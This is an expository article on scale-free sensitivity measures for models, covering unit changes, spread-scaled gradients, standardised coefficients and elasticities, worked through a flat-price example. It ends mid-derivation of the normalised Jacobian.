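# Scale-free sensitivity measures: elasticities, log-derivatives and the units of saliency

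## How a change of units changes a gradient

A sensitivity measure describes how strongly a model's output responds to one of its inputs. The most basic is the partial derivative, which is the change in the output per unit of change in that input, for a very small change and with every other input fixed. Its size depends on the input's unit, so measuring the input in kilometres instead of metres makes the derivative a thousand times larger. Scale-free sensitivity measures combine derivatives with other quantities, such as the value of the input, the value of the output or the spread of the data, so that the units cancel. Economists have used one of them, the elasticity, for more than a century, and researchers who try to explain neural networks' predictions use several others.

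The gradient of a model is the list of its partial derivatives at one input. Software can compute it with little computation even for a large network, by applying the chain rule to each step of the calculation. Weather forecasters call this quantity adjoint sensitivity, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), and use it to trace one number in a forecast back to the initial conditions.

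An attribution is a number that describes the part an input played in one prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attribution as a way of distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the inputs. They distinguish it from a causal effect, which is the change in the outcome that would result from intervening on the input. The gradient often serves as a rough attribution. For an image classifier, colouring each pixel by the size of its derivative produces a saliency map.

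### The price of a flat

A model small enough to work by hand shows the difficulty. It predicts the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, as

price = 50 + 2·area + 5·rooms,

with the area in square metres. A flat of 100 square metres with 4 rooms comes out at 50 + 200 + 20 = 270, or 270,000 euros. The gradient is (2, 5): two thousand euros per square metre and five thousand euros per room. Some measures need more than the flat and the formula, so let the flat belong to a dataset in which the standard deviation is 20 square metres for area and 1.5 for rooms, and let there be a second flat to compare it with, of 90 square metres and 4 rooms, which the model prices at 250.

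Ranked by gradient, rooms come first, with 5 against 2 for area. If the estate agent instead records areas in hundreds of square metres, the flat has an area of 1, and the formula has to become 50 + 200·area + 5·rooms to keep the prediction at 270. The gradient is now (200, 5), so area comes first by a factor of forty, even though the flat and the model's predictions for all flats are unchanged.

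| Unit of area | Area of the flat | Derivative for area | Derivative for rooms | Larger derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square foot | 1,076 | 0.19 | 5 | rooms |
| square metre | 100 | 2 | 5 | rooms |
| hundred square metres | 1 | 200 | 5 | area |

With a unit of two and a half square metres the two features would tie.

### The general rule

Let $f$ be any differentiable model with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and output $y$. A change of units multiplies each input by a positive constant $c_i$ and the output by a positive constant $k$, so that $x_i' = c_i x_i$ and $y' = k y$. To make the same predictions as before, the rewritten model $g$ must convert its inputs back to the old units, apply $f$, and convert the result to the new output unit:

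$$g(x_1', \dots, x_n') = k \, f\!\left(\frac{x_1'}{c_1}, \dots, \frac{x_n'}{c_n}\right).$$

The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i'} = \frac{k}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The model need not be linear. If area is measured in hundreds of square metres, $c$ is 1/100 and $k$ is 1, so the derivative with respect to area goes from 2 to 200. If price is measured in euros instead of thousands of euros, $k$ is 1,000, and the gradient goes from (2, 5) to (2,000, 5,000).

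The same arithmetic holds inside a neural network, where the intermediate numbers have no physical unit. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, treat each of these numbers as if it had one, and prove that multiplying it by $c$ divides the corresponding gradient of the loss by $c$. They assume that the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, has no unit, so $k$ is 1. The length of a gradient, a common summary of sensitivity, therefore also changes with the unit. For the flat, it is $\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2}$, about 5.4, with area in square metres and about 200 with area in hundreds of square metres. Neither figure means much, because the sum under the root adds euros per square metre to euros per room.

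The rule applies whenever a network is trained on standardised data, meaning data with the mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. In *Ensembles of Neural Surrogates for Parametric Sensitivity in Ocean Modeling*, Sun, Egele and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a computationally demanding ocean simulation. They wanted to know how the simulated ocean responds to one setting, the strength of mixing by eddies too small for the simulation's grid. The factor $\sigma_{\text{output}}/\sigma_{\text{input}}$ converts the derivative of a standardised output with respect to the standardised setting to physical units, and it is $k/c_i$ with the two standard deviations as conversion constants. But they wanted to differentiate half the sum of the squared ocean variables, and no single factor converts that quantity, because subtracting a mean before squaring changes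 the values being squared. So they built the conversions into the network and differentiated the whole chain in the original units.

The factor $k$ is the same for every input. In the ratio of two partial derivatives it drops out:

$$\frac{\partial g/\partial x_i'}{\partial g/\partial x_j'} = \frac{c_j}{c_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f/\partial x_i}{\partial f/\partial x_j}.$$

Stating the price in euros or yen therefore doesn't change the order of area and rooms. Ranking the features of a single prediction requires only that the input units cancel. The output unit matters when comparing sensitivities across outputs, such as the sensitivity of a price to area and the sensitivity of a heating bill to area. The raw gradient is safe for ranking two inputs if they share a unit and any change of unit applies to both, because then $c_i = c_j$ in the formula and their order cannot change. This is true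 of pixel brightnesses in a greyscale image, but not of area and rooms, which have different units.

### Rewriting a model and retraining it

The change from square metres to hundreds of square metres is an example of what Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, call a passive symmetry, which comes from a choice in how to represent the data. A passive symmetry is exact and holds by definition, while an active symmetry is a regularity in the world that an experiment could refute. Their example is a folding protein. It takes an experiment to find out whether the protein folds the same way upside down, since gravity might play a part, but the fold cannot depend on the axes a chemist uses to record the positions of the atoms.

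Whether doubling both the area and the number of rooms of a flat doubles its price depends on the market. In the model, the doubled flat, with 200 square metres and 8 rooms, costs 490, well short of twice the original price, which would be 540. But the price does not depend on whether the agent measures in metres or feet, whatever the market is like.

The symmetry holds only if we convert everything that has a unit, including the constants. The 2 in the formula stands for two thousand euros per square metre. Someone who enters an area of 1 into the old formula gets a price of 72, which is wrong. Villar and colleagues stress that this condition can be hard to meet in physics, where the relevant constant may be one that nobody has yet thought to include.

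If a change of units alone can reverse a ranking of features, the ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice, which is the argument for scale-free measures. Villar and colleagues discuss the same defect in principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. The technique is sound when all the features have the same unit, but with mixed units its result depends on which units the investigator chose.

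People also use "rescaling" to mean converting the dataset and then training a new model on it, which is easy to confuse with the first procedure. The outcome is the same in the simplest case, ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors. If it would have found 2 per square metre on the original data, it finds 200 per hundred square metres on the converted data. Most modern training methods don't guarantee this equivalence.

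One reason is that many of them penalise large coefficients. The lasso, a widely used form of regression, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. For the flat, that sum is 7 with area in square metres and 205 with area in hundreds of square metres. The two formulas are the same function, but the lasso penalises the area coefficient far more heavily in the second. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to real datasets under two scalings and converted the coefficients back to the original units. On a housing dataset, one coefficient was −1.4 under the first scaling and −0.78 under the second, and another went from 0.27 to zero. On a dataset of chemical compounds, the five largest coefficients from the first fit were all zero in the second.

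The other reason is gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks. Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, explains that each step seeks the greatest improvement for a given numerical change in the parameters, and that these numbers depend on the representation. If area is measured in hundreds of square metres, its coefficient is 100 times larger and the derivative of the loss with respect to it is 100 times smaller. After conversion back to square metres, a single step at the same learning rate therefore moves the coefficient only a ten-thousandth as far as before, while the coefficient for rooms moves as usual. Two training runs that begin with the same function then differ after the first step. In a linear model both may still eventually reach the same best fit, but a neural network can settle on different solutions. Ollivier demonstrated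 the effect of representation with a small network that had to reproduce a string of fifty binary digits, three quarters of them ones. The network learned this string faster than the same string with zeros and ones exchanged.

The size of the effect depends strongly on the kind of model. In *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) trained 14 kinds of model on 16 datasets, without scaling and under 12 kinds of scaling. One of these, dividing each feature by its largest absolute value, only changes the units. It raised a neural network's accuracy from 30 to 91 per cent on a dataset of seven varieties of dry bean. On a set of 414 property valuations, it lowered the share of price variance that the network explained from 0.62 to 0.56, but the test set had only about 120 properties, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. A random forest,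 which averages many decision trees, explained 0.74 of the variance in property prices with or without the scaling, because trees split the data at thresholds that change with the units.

Only rewriting the function in new units tests a sensitivity measure, because the function stays the same and any change in the sensitivity comes from the measure. Retraining may produce a different function, so the sensitivities before and after may differ and both be right.

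### Scales with and without a true zero

Every conversion so far has been a multiplication. That is enough for lengths and prices, but converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also requires an addition. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, drew the distinction between ratio and interval scales that is still in use. On a ratio scale the only permissible change is $x' = ax$, as from inches to feet, and zero means that there is none of the quantity. An interval scale also permits $x' = ax + b$, and the position of zero is a convention. Stevens's examples are temperatures in Celsius and calendar dates. In both cases $a$ must be positive (Narens, 1981). Stevens includes counting among the ratio scales, so multiplication is enough to convert the flat's area, price and number of rooms.

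The year of construction is a harder case. Suppose the model adds 0.3 thousand euros for each later year. The derivative is 0.3 on any calendar with years of the same length, because a constant shift disappears on differentiation. But the product of the derivative and the input depends on where the calendar starts. For a flat from 1990, it is 597 thousand euros if years are counted from the start of the common era and 27 thousand if they are counted from 1900. The shift leaves the standard deviation unchanged, but it does change logarithms, which Stevens allows only on ratio scales.

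### Five ways to remove the input's unit

Since a change of unit divides the derivative by $c_i$, multiplying the derivative by a quantity that the same change multiplies by $c_i$ cancels the effect. Four of the five main proposals do this, or something close to it. The spread-scaled gradient uses the standard deviation of the input in a dataset. The elasticity uses the value of the input and also divides by the output, which gives the percentage change in the output per one per cent change in the input. Gradient times input also uses the value of the input, but leaves the result in the unit of the output. Methods with a reference point use the difference between the actual input and another input chosen for comparison, such as the flat of 90 square metres. The fifth proposal, dimensional analysis, combines the measured quantities into unitless products and ratios before anyone takes a derivative.

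## Gradients in stated units and gradients per standard deviation

The gradient for a single input is complete once its unit is stated. A price of 2,000 euros per square metre is the same as 186 euros per square foot, and a buyer can use either. Area and rooms changed places in the ranking only because 2 and 5 were compared without their units.

*Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) cites a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches and 1,549 with height in miles. Both are correct, but only the slope in inches is easy to interpret, since it means that an extra inch goes with earnings about 2.4 per cent higher. Gelman is content to keep units that readers know well, such as percentage points of vote per percentage point of unemployment in a model of elections.

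The gradient gives the change in the prediction for one more unit of an input, and many decisions depend on that quantity. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, invents a regression of yearly visits to the doctor on the fruit a person eats each week. Each weekly apple is associated with 1.5 fewer visits, and each weekly orange with 0.25 fewer. Someone who can have only one more piece of fruit should take the apple. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar buys either two apples, for three fewer visits, or twenty oranges, for five fewer. The coefficients are the same in both comparisons, but the common unit changes from a piece of fruit to a dollar.

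The same reasoning works for the flat. Suppose an extension costs 4,000 euros per square metre, and a wall that turns one large room into two costs 3,000 euros. A euro spent on the extension adds 0.5 euros to the predicted price, and a euro spent on the wall adds about 1.7. These are pure numbers, and calculating them requires only the gradient and two builders' quotes, not a dataset.

The pixels of a greyscale image already share a unit, so their gradients can be compared without rescaling. Scaling each gradient by the pixel's standard deviation could even hide the network's sensitivity to some pixels. In a collection of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, a corner pixel may be black in every image. Its standard deviation is then zero, so any measure that multiplies by it is also zero, even if the gradient shows that the network's output is highly sensitive to that pixel.

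Adding a constant to a variable also leaves the gradient unchanged, as in the year of construction example, so the gradient is as usable on an interval scale as on a ratio scale.

### Scaling by the spread

Sometimes there are no costs to put area and rooms on a common footing, and the question is simply which of them matters more. The spread-scaled gradient takes its common footing from the data. It multiplies each partial derivative by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its input:

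$$s_i = \sigma_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the flat's dataset, the standard deviations are 20 square metres and 1.5 rooms. Multiplying each derivative by its standard deviation gives 2 × 20 = 40 for area and 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 for rooms, both in thousands of euros. A typical difference in area goes with a difference of 40,000 euros in the predicted price, and a typical difference in rooms goes with 7,500 euros. If area is measured in hundreds of square metres, the derivative is 200 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the product is still 40.

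The measure survives shifts as well as rescaling. Let $x_i' = c_i x_i + b_i$ and $y' = k y + m$, with $c_i$ and $k$ positive. The constants $b_i$ and $m$ affect neither derivatives nor standard deviations. The derivative gains the factor $k/c_i$ and the standard deviation of the input gains $c_i$, so $s_i$ gains only $k$, the factor for the output's unit. Dividing by the output's standard deviation $\sigma_y$ removes that too:

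$$\frac{\sigma_i'}{\sigma_y'}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i'} = \frac{c_i \sigma_i}{k \sigma_y}\cdot\frac{k}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_y}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The result has no units. If area and rooms were uncorrelated in the dataset, the predicted prices would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40^2 + 7.5^2}$, about 40.7, and the scores would be 0.98 for area and 0.18 for rooms. The squares of these scores add up to 1 and give each feature's share of the variance in predicted prices, 97 per cent for area and 3 per cent for rooms. When the features are correlated, as area and rooms usually are, the variance also includes a covariance term, so the squared scores no longer add up to 1.

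In linear regression this number is the standardised coefficient, which social scientists have long used. To get it, a researcher can standardise all the variables before fitting the regression, or fit in the original units and multiply each slope by $\sigma_i/\sigma_y$. The same expression appears in global sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs carries over to its output. Saltelli and colleagues, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, call it the sigma-normalised derivative. In this field, $\sigma_i$ is the modeller's uncertainty about an input and need not come from a dataset.

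Multiplying the gradient by the standard deviation can mislead in a curved model, because a standard deviation is not a small step. Take $y = x^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At $x = 0$ the derivative and the spread-scaled gradient are both zero, but moving one standard deviation in either direction raises $y$ by 1. For nonlinear models, Gelman prefers graphs and suggests comparing the predictions one standard deviation below and above the mean as a default number. Here that comparison also gives zero, because both predictions are 1.

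### Averaging over a dataset

The flat's price rises by the same amount for each extra square metre, but a neural network's derivative usually differs from one data point to the next. Researchers who want one figure per input therefore have to summarise many derivatives.

*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes an R package that computes three summaries of the derivative over the dataset: its mean, standard deviation and root mean square. The paper calls the last one "mean squared sensitivity", although its formula takes the square root. The standard deviation of the derivative shows how much the model's response varies from point to point. The mean square equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation.

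A test of the package used a small network that had learned $Y = X_1^2 - 0.5 X_2$ from noisy data. The network also had a third input, $X_3$, which is not in the formula.

| Input | True derivative | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $2X_1$ | −0.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| $X_2$ | −0.5 | −0.49 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The mean alone would make $X_1$ look as irrelevant as $X_3$, because the positive and negative derivatives for $X_1$ cancel, but the root mean square ranks $X_1$ first. Pizarroso and colleagues read a large standard deviation of the derivative as a sign that the output is nonlinear in the input, but an interaction between inputs also produces one. If $Y = X_1 X_2$, the output is linear in $X_1$ for any fixed $X_2$, but the derivative with respect to $X_1$ is $X_2$, so it varies whenever $X_2$ does.

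All the inputs in this test had a standard deviation of 1, so the plain and spread-scaled gradients were the same. For other data, the developers advise users to normalise the inputs because the units may otherwise produce misleading results. When a network takes standardised inputs, the derivative with respect to each input is $\sigma_i$ times the derivative in the original unit, so the package reports averages of spread-scaled gradients even though its formulas contain no $\sigma_i$.

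Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, also use the root mean square, but express it as a share of 100. If $r_j$ is the root mean square of the derivative for input $j$, and there are $p$ inputs, the share of input $j$ is

$$100 \cdot \frac{r_j}{r_1 + \dots + r_p}.$$

This removes the output's unit, because $k$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, but the inputs' units remain. In a simulation with five inputs of standard deviation 1, a network was trained on $\cos X_1 + \sin X_2 + 2X_3 + X_4 + X_5/100$ plus noise. The formula itself gives shares of about 15, 17, 45, 23 and 0.2 percent. The network's shares followed this pattern: the share for $X_3$ was twice that for $X_4$, and the share for $X_5$ was close to zero.

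They then applied the measure to 30,000 records of credit card customers, using 23 features to predict default. A network that used only the ten or so features that accounted for 90 per cent of the total importance misclassified 18.5 per cent of the test cases, compared with 18.7 per cent for the network with all 23. The dropped features were of little use, at least alongside the others. The order of the remaining features is less certain, because they include a credit limit in money and an age in years, and the description of the experiment does not mention scaling. Without scaling, changing the currency would reorder the list.

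Horel and Giesecke built a statistical test on the same idea in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2019). The test statistic is a weighted average of the squared derivative, and the null hypothesis is that the input has no effect, so the derivative is zero everywhere. They worked out how the statistic behaves in large samples, so users don't have to retrain the network on many resampled datasets. The hypothesis doesn't depend on the input's units, since a derivative that is zero per metre is also zero per foot. But a significant result shows only that an input has some effect, and with enough data even a tiny effect becomes significant.

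A root mean square can also hide a strong response in a small part of the data. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, replace the exponent 2 with a variable $\alpha$:

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x^i)\right|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Here $x^i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ data points. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the mean absolute derivative, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is the root mean square. As $\alpha$ grows, the largest derivatives count for more, and in the limit only the maximum matters. A plot of the value against $\alpha$ is flat for an input with a constant derivative and rises for one whose effect is concentrated in a few places. As with the older package, the variables need to be on comparable scales first.

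For a small network trained on California house prices, the curves ranked longitude and latitude as the most important inputs. Longitude had the larger average effect, but latitude had the largest derivative at any single point. SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs, put location near the bottom. So did a method that shuffles an input's values and records how much the error grows. Pizarroso and colleagues cite the high prices along the coast in support of their ranking, but those prices are evidence about the housing market, and the network may not have learned the pattern.

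Their artificial example shows a risk in large values of $\alpha$. The formula was $X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3}$, again with inputs of standard deviation 1, and the curve for $X_3$ rose sharply at high $\alpha$. They conclude that near zero a change in $X_3$ causes large changes in the output, but the cube root is steep only over a very short distance. Moving $X_3$ from −3 to 3 changes the output by 0.29, while the same move in $X_2$ changes it by 12. The derivative of a cube root grows without limit near zero, so the height of the curve at high $\alpha$ depends mostly on how close the nearest data point is to zero.

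### The same model in another population

A gradient per standard deviation doesn't depend on the choice of unit, but it does depend on the dataset. Suppose the price formula also holds on a housing estate where the flats are all nearly the same size, and that area and rooms are again uncorrelated. The standard deviation of area there is 3 square metres, while that of rooms is still 1.5, because the builders divided the same floor space in different ways.

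| Dataset | Spread of area | Spread of rooms | Spread-scaled gradient, area | Spread-scaled gradient, rooms | Pure numbers (area, rooms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 m² | 1.5 | 40 | 7.5 | 0.98, 0.18 |
| Estate | 3 m² | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 0.62, 0.78 |

A flat of 100 square metres with 4 rooms costs 270,000 euros in both places, and one more square metre adds 2,000 euros in both. Yet area ranks first in the original dataset, while rooms rank first on the estate. In the last column, the score for rooms rises from 0.18 to 0.78, although neither the value of a room nor the spread in the number of rooms has changed. The score rises because areas vary less on the estate, which makes prices vary less too.

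This is the main objection to standardised coefficients. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) made it in epidemiology, in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, and King made it in political science the same year, in his catalogue of statistical mistakes. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* had earlier advised against using standardised coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations, and the University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* lists attacks on them from as early as 1961.

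King demonstrates the point with three observations, in which $x$ is 2, 4 and 4 and $y$ is 5, 5 and 6. The regression slope is 0.25 and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. He then adds a fourth observation, $x = 20$ and $y = 9.5$, which lies exactly on the fitted line. The slope stays at 0.25, but the standard deviation of $x$ rises from 1.16 to 8.39 and the standardised coefficient nearly doubles, to 0.98. The relationship between $x$ and $y$ has not changed, but the data now cover a wider range, so the line accounts for more of the variation in $y$.

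He goes further and argues that standardising adds no information, so two coefficients that had no common unit before it cannot be comparable after it. This is hard to reconcile with his other complaint, that a standardised coefficient mixes the relationship with the variance of the input. The variance is also information, but about the population rather than the relationship.

Some questions are about a particular population. If someone asks why prices differ between flats on the estate, the answer is mostly the number of rooms, since the floor areas hardly differ. A valuer who wants to know how much another square metre would add needs the plain gradient. Both answers can be right about the same formula, provided the writer states which question each one answers and, for the gradient per standard deviation, which dataset was used. King (1991), in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More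 Questionable Than Causal Inference*, later accepted some qualification of his attack on standardised coefficients and credited the political scientist Robert Luskin with showing how to get useful information from them.

Gelman grants the objection about populations but still recommends routinely scaling by the spread and reporting the results next to the original coefficients, because the usual alternative is whatever units the data file happens to contain. In a regression of Americans' party loyalties on survey data from 1992, the raw coefficient was −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for each point on a scale of the parents' party loyalty. After he divided the numeric inputs by two standard deviations, the coefficient for the parents' party was 1.66, much larger in size than the coefficient for being Black.

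Gelman uses two standard deviations because of yes-or-no features. Suppose a balcony adds 15,000 euros to a flat's price. If half the flats have one, the standard deviation of the feature is 0.5 and the spread-scaled gradient is 7,500 euros, half the balcony's effect. Using two standard deviations gives the full 15,000. But if only one flat in ten has a balcony, two standard deviations come to 0.6 and the figure drops to 9,000, so he leaves yes-or-no features unscaled by default. King would never standardise them, because their spread depends on how common the feature is.

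Even within one population, there is a choice of standard deviation. A partial derivative holds the other inputs fixed, but the ordinary standard deviation of area includes variation that accompanies differences in the number of rooms. *Odds per Adjusted Standard Deviation* (Hopper, 2015) proposes comparing how well risk factors separate patients from healthy people by using the standard deviation that remains in each factor after adjusting for the others. If area and rooms have a correlation of 0.8 in the original dataset, the standard deviation of area is only about 12 square metres among flats with the same number of rooms, and that of rooms is 0.9 among flats of the same area. The scores for area and rooms fall from 40 and 7.5 to 24 and 4.5. With two inputs, the ratio between the scores stays the same, but with three or more, the adjustment can change their order.

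## Elasticities and other log-derivatives

The elasticity is the percentage change in the prediction per one per cent change in an input. Computing it requires only the flat and the model, whereas the spread-scaled gradient also requires a dataset, and its value changes with the population.

The idea comes from the study of demand. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall called demand elastic if a small fall in price makes people buy much more, and he defined a numerical measure of this in a footnote. If a 1 per cent fall in price raises the amount bought by 2 per cent, the elasticity is two. Econlib's *Elasticity and Its Expansion* credits Marshall as the first to quantify buyers' sensitivity to price.

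Marshall's chapter discusses tea, wheat, salt, water and housing. The slope of a demand curve for tea is in pounds of tea per penny, while the slope for wheat might be in bushels per shilling, so we need percentage changes to compare how strongly the two demands respond to price. A seller can also use percentages to tell whether a small price cut will raise revenue. Revenue is price times quantity, so it rises if the quantity sold grows by a larger percentage than the price falls, which happens when the elasticity is above one.

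For a model $f$ with output $y$, the elasticity with respect to input $i$ is

$$E_i = \frac{x_i}{y}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Marshall left out the minus sign that this formula would give for demand. For the flat of 100 square metres and 4 rooms, the elasticity is 2 × 100/270 = 0.741 for area and 5 × 4/270 = 0.074 for rooms, so the elasticity for area is ten times as large. One per cent more area is one square metre, which adds 2,000 euros, or 0.741 per cent of the price. Measuring area in hundreds of square metres gives 200 × 1/270, which is also 0.741.

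The units cancel in general. A change of units multiplies $x_i$ by $c_i$, $y$ by $k$ and the derivative by $k/c_i$, so the elasticity is multiplied by $(c_i/k)(k/c_i) = 1$. LibreTexts' *Elasticity* gives the same proof for a demand curve.

Marshall's footnote also shows how to read the elasticity off a graph with quantity on the horizontal axis and price on the vertical one. The tangent to the demand curve at a point $P$ meets the quantity axis at $T$ and the price axis at $t$, and the elasticity is the length $PT$ divided by $Pt$. Changing the unit of price or quantity stretches the graph along one axis, but $P$ still divides the line from $T$ to $t$ in the same ratio.

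### Slopes on logarithmic axes

A small change in the logarithm of a quantity is the same as a small proportional change in the quantity, because $d\log y = dy/y$. The elasticity is therefore the derivative of $\log y$ with respect to $\log x_i$, as long as both are positive:

$$\frac{\partial \log y}{\partial \log x_i} = \frac{\partial y / y}{\partial x_i / x_i} = \frac{x_i}{y}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

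Elasticity is the slope of the curve on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Since $\log(c x) = \log c + \log x$, a change of units shifts the curve sideways or up and down without changing its slope. A power law $y = a x^b$ becomes a straight line with slope $b$, so its elasticity is $b$ everywhere. The elasticity of a straight line on ordinary axes usually varies. A flat of 200 square metres with 4 rooms costs 470,000 euros, and its elasticity for area is 400/470 = 0.85 instead of 0.741, although each square metre still adds 2,000 euros.

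A model can also work in logarithms from the start. *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts the logarithm of demand for each product from the logarithms of the prices, so the elasticities are the network's gradient. They include cross-price elasticities, such as the effect of the price of tea on the demand for coffee. The model computes cross-price elasticities only for selected pairs of products and sets the rest to zero by assumption.

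A semi-elasticity is a derivative that takes the logarithm of only one of the two variables. Usually that variable is the output, and the semi-elasticity is the percentage change in the output per unit of input, as in Gelman's slope of 0.024 for the logarithm of earnings on height in inches. Some writers also use the term when only the input is logged, which makes the derivative equal to gradient times input.

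| Logarithm taken of | Formula | Area | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | $\partial f/\partial x_i$ | 2,000 euros per m² | 5,000 euros per room |
| output | $(1/y)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ | 0.74% per m² | 1.85% per room |
| input | $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ | 200,000 euros | 20,000 euros |
| both | $(x_i/y)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ | 0.741 | 0.074 |

Dividing by the output scales every entry in a row by the same factor, so it cannot change the order of the features. Rooms come first in the top two rows and area in the bottom two. The semi-elasticity in the second row is useful for inputs such as the year of construction, because it doesn't multiply by the input and so doesn't depend on where the calendar starts. If each later year of construction adds 300 euros to a price of 270,000 euros, the semi-elasticity is 0.11 per cent per year.

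### Elasticity between two points

All these derivatives describe very small changes. For two points some distance apart, economists use the arc elasticity, the ratio of two percentage changes. The result depends on which point the percentages are calculated from. In Marshall's made-up example, a market sells 1,000 pounds of peas at 4 pence a pound and 5,000 pounds at 2 pence. When the price falls from 4 pence to 2, it drops by 50 per cent and the quantity rises by 400 per cent, so the elasticity is −8. When the price rises from 2 pence to 4, it increases by 100 per cent and the quantity falls by 80 per cent, so the elasticity is −0.8.

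The usual remedy is to express each change as a percentage of the midpoint between the two values. The quantity changes by 4,000/3,000 and the price by −2/3, so the arc elasticity is −2 in both directions. Marshall also splits the sales by class. The rich buy 500 pounds at 4 pence and 800 at 2 pence, an arc elasticity of −0.69, while the poor go from 100 to 1,700 pounds, an arc elasticity of −2.67. These figures agree with Marshall's remark that the rich would buy little more of many common foods however cheap they became. Differences in logarithms are also symmetrical and give an elasticity of −2.32 for the whole market, which is the slope of the straight line joining the two points on logarithmic axes.

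The choice hardly matters for the two flats of 100 and 90 square metres, priced at 270 and 250. The midpoint formula gives 0.731, between the point elasticities of 0.720 for the smaller flat and 0.741 for the larger.

### Every unit-free measure is a function of the elasticities

Many other formulas also cancel the units, such as squaring the elasticities or dividing each by their sum. But any unit-free quantity that depends only on the inputs, the output and the gradient at one point can be computed from the elasticities and the signs.

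The proof uses a special choice of units. Suppose that no input is zero and that the output isn't zero either. Measure each quantity in multiples of its own size, so that $c_i = 1/|x_i|$ and $k = 1/|y|$. Each input now has the value $s_i$, which is 1 if the input is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the output has the value $t$, which is 1 or −1 in the same way. By the general rule for a change of units, the entries of the gradient become

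$$\frac{k}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{|x_i|}{|y|}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = s_i\, t\, E_i.$$

The gradient in these units is therefore the list of elasticities, up to signs. Now let $Q$ be any formula that takes the inputs, the output and the gradient and gives the same result in all units. It must give the same result in the special units as in the original ones:

$$Q(x,\, y,\, \nabla f) = Q\big((s_1, \dots, s_n),\; t,\; (s_1 t E_1, \dots, s_n t E_n)\big).$$

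The right-hand side contains only signs and elasticities, so $Q$ is a function of them. $\blacksquare$

For the flat, the special units are 100 square metres, 4 rooms and 270,000 euros. The flat then has an area of 1, 1 unit of rooms and a price of 1, and the formula becomes

price = 0.185 + 0.741·area + 0.074·rooms.

The coefficients are the elasticities. Any unit-free measure of this flat's local sensitivity that uses only the flat, its price and the gradient must be based on 0.741 and 0.074.

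If only the units of the inputs have to cancel, the same argument works with $k = 1$. Every such measure is then a function of the output, the signs and the products $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

The proof is a strong argument for the elasticity, but it restricts what the formula may use. It doesn't cover the spread-scaled gradient, which uses a standard deviation, or $x_i^2\,(\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2)/y$, which has no unit but uses a second derivative. The proof also assumes that each input's unit can change independently. Two pixels of a greyscale image share a unit, so the ratio of their derivatives has no unit, yet it depends on the ratio of their brightnesses as well as on their elasticities.

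When an input is zero, a formula that gives the same result in all units can use only the sign of the derivative. Suppose the model also adds 1,000 euros per square metre of balcony, and this flat has no balcony. The balcony's area is zero in every unit, but its derivative can take any positive value, depending on the unit. The formula therefore can't distinguish a derivative of 1,000 euros per square metre from one of 10,000. It can show only whether a balcony would raise the price, lower it or leave it unchanged. The elasticity doesn't show even that, because it is zero for any derivative. If instead the output is zero, the elasticities don't exist, but the ratios between the products $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ still have no unit. Zero and negative values raise a further difficulty on scales where the position of zero is a convention.

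### The normalised Jacobian

A model with several outputs has an elasticity for each pair of output and input. The matrix of these numbers is the normalised Jacobian. If $J$ is the ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial y_i/\partial x_j$, then

$$N = \operatorname{diag}(y)^{-1}\, J\, \operatorname{diag}(x), \qquad N_{ij} = \frac{x_j}{y_i}\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j},$$

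where $\operatorname{diag}(x)$ is the matrix with the entries of $x$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A neural network applies one layer after another, and by the chain rule the ordinary Jacobians of the layers multiply. So do the normalised ones. Let the first layer turn $x$ into hidden values $h$, and let the second turn $h$ into $y$. Then

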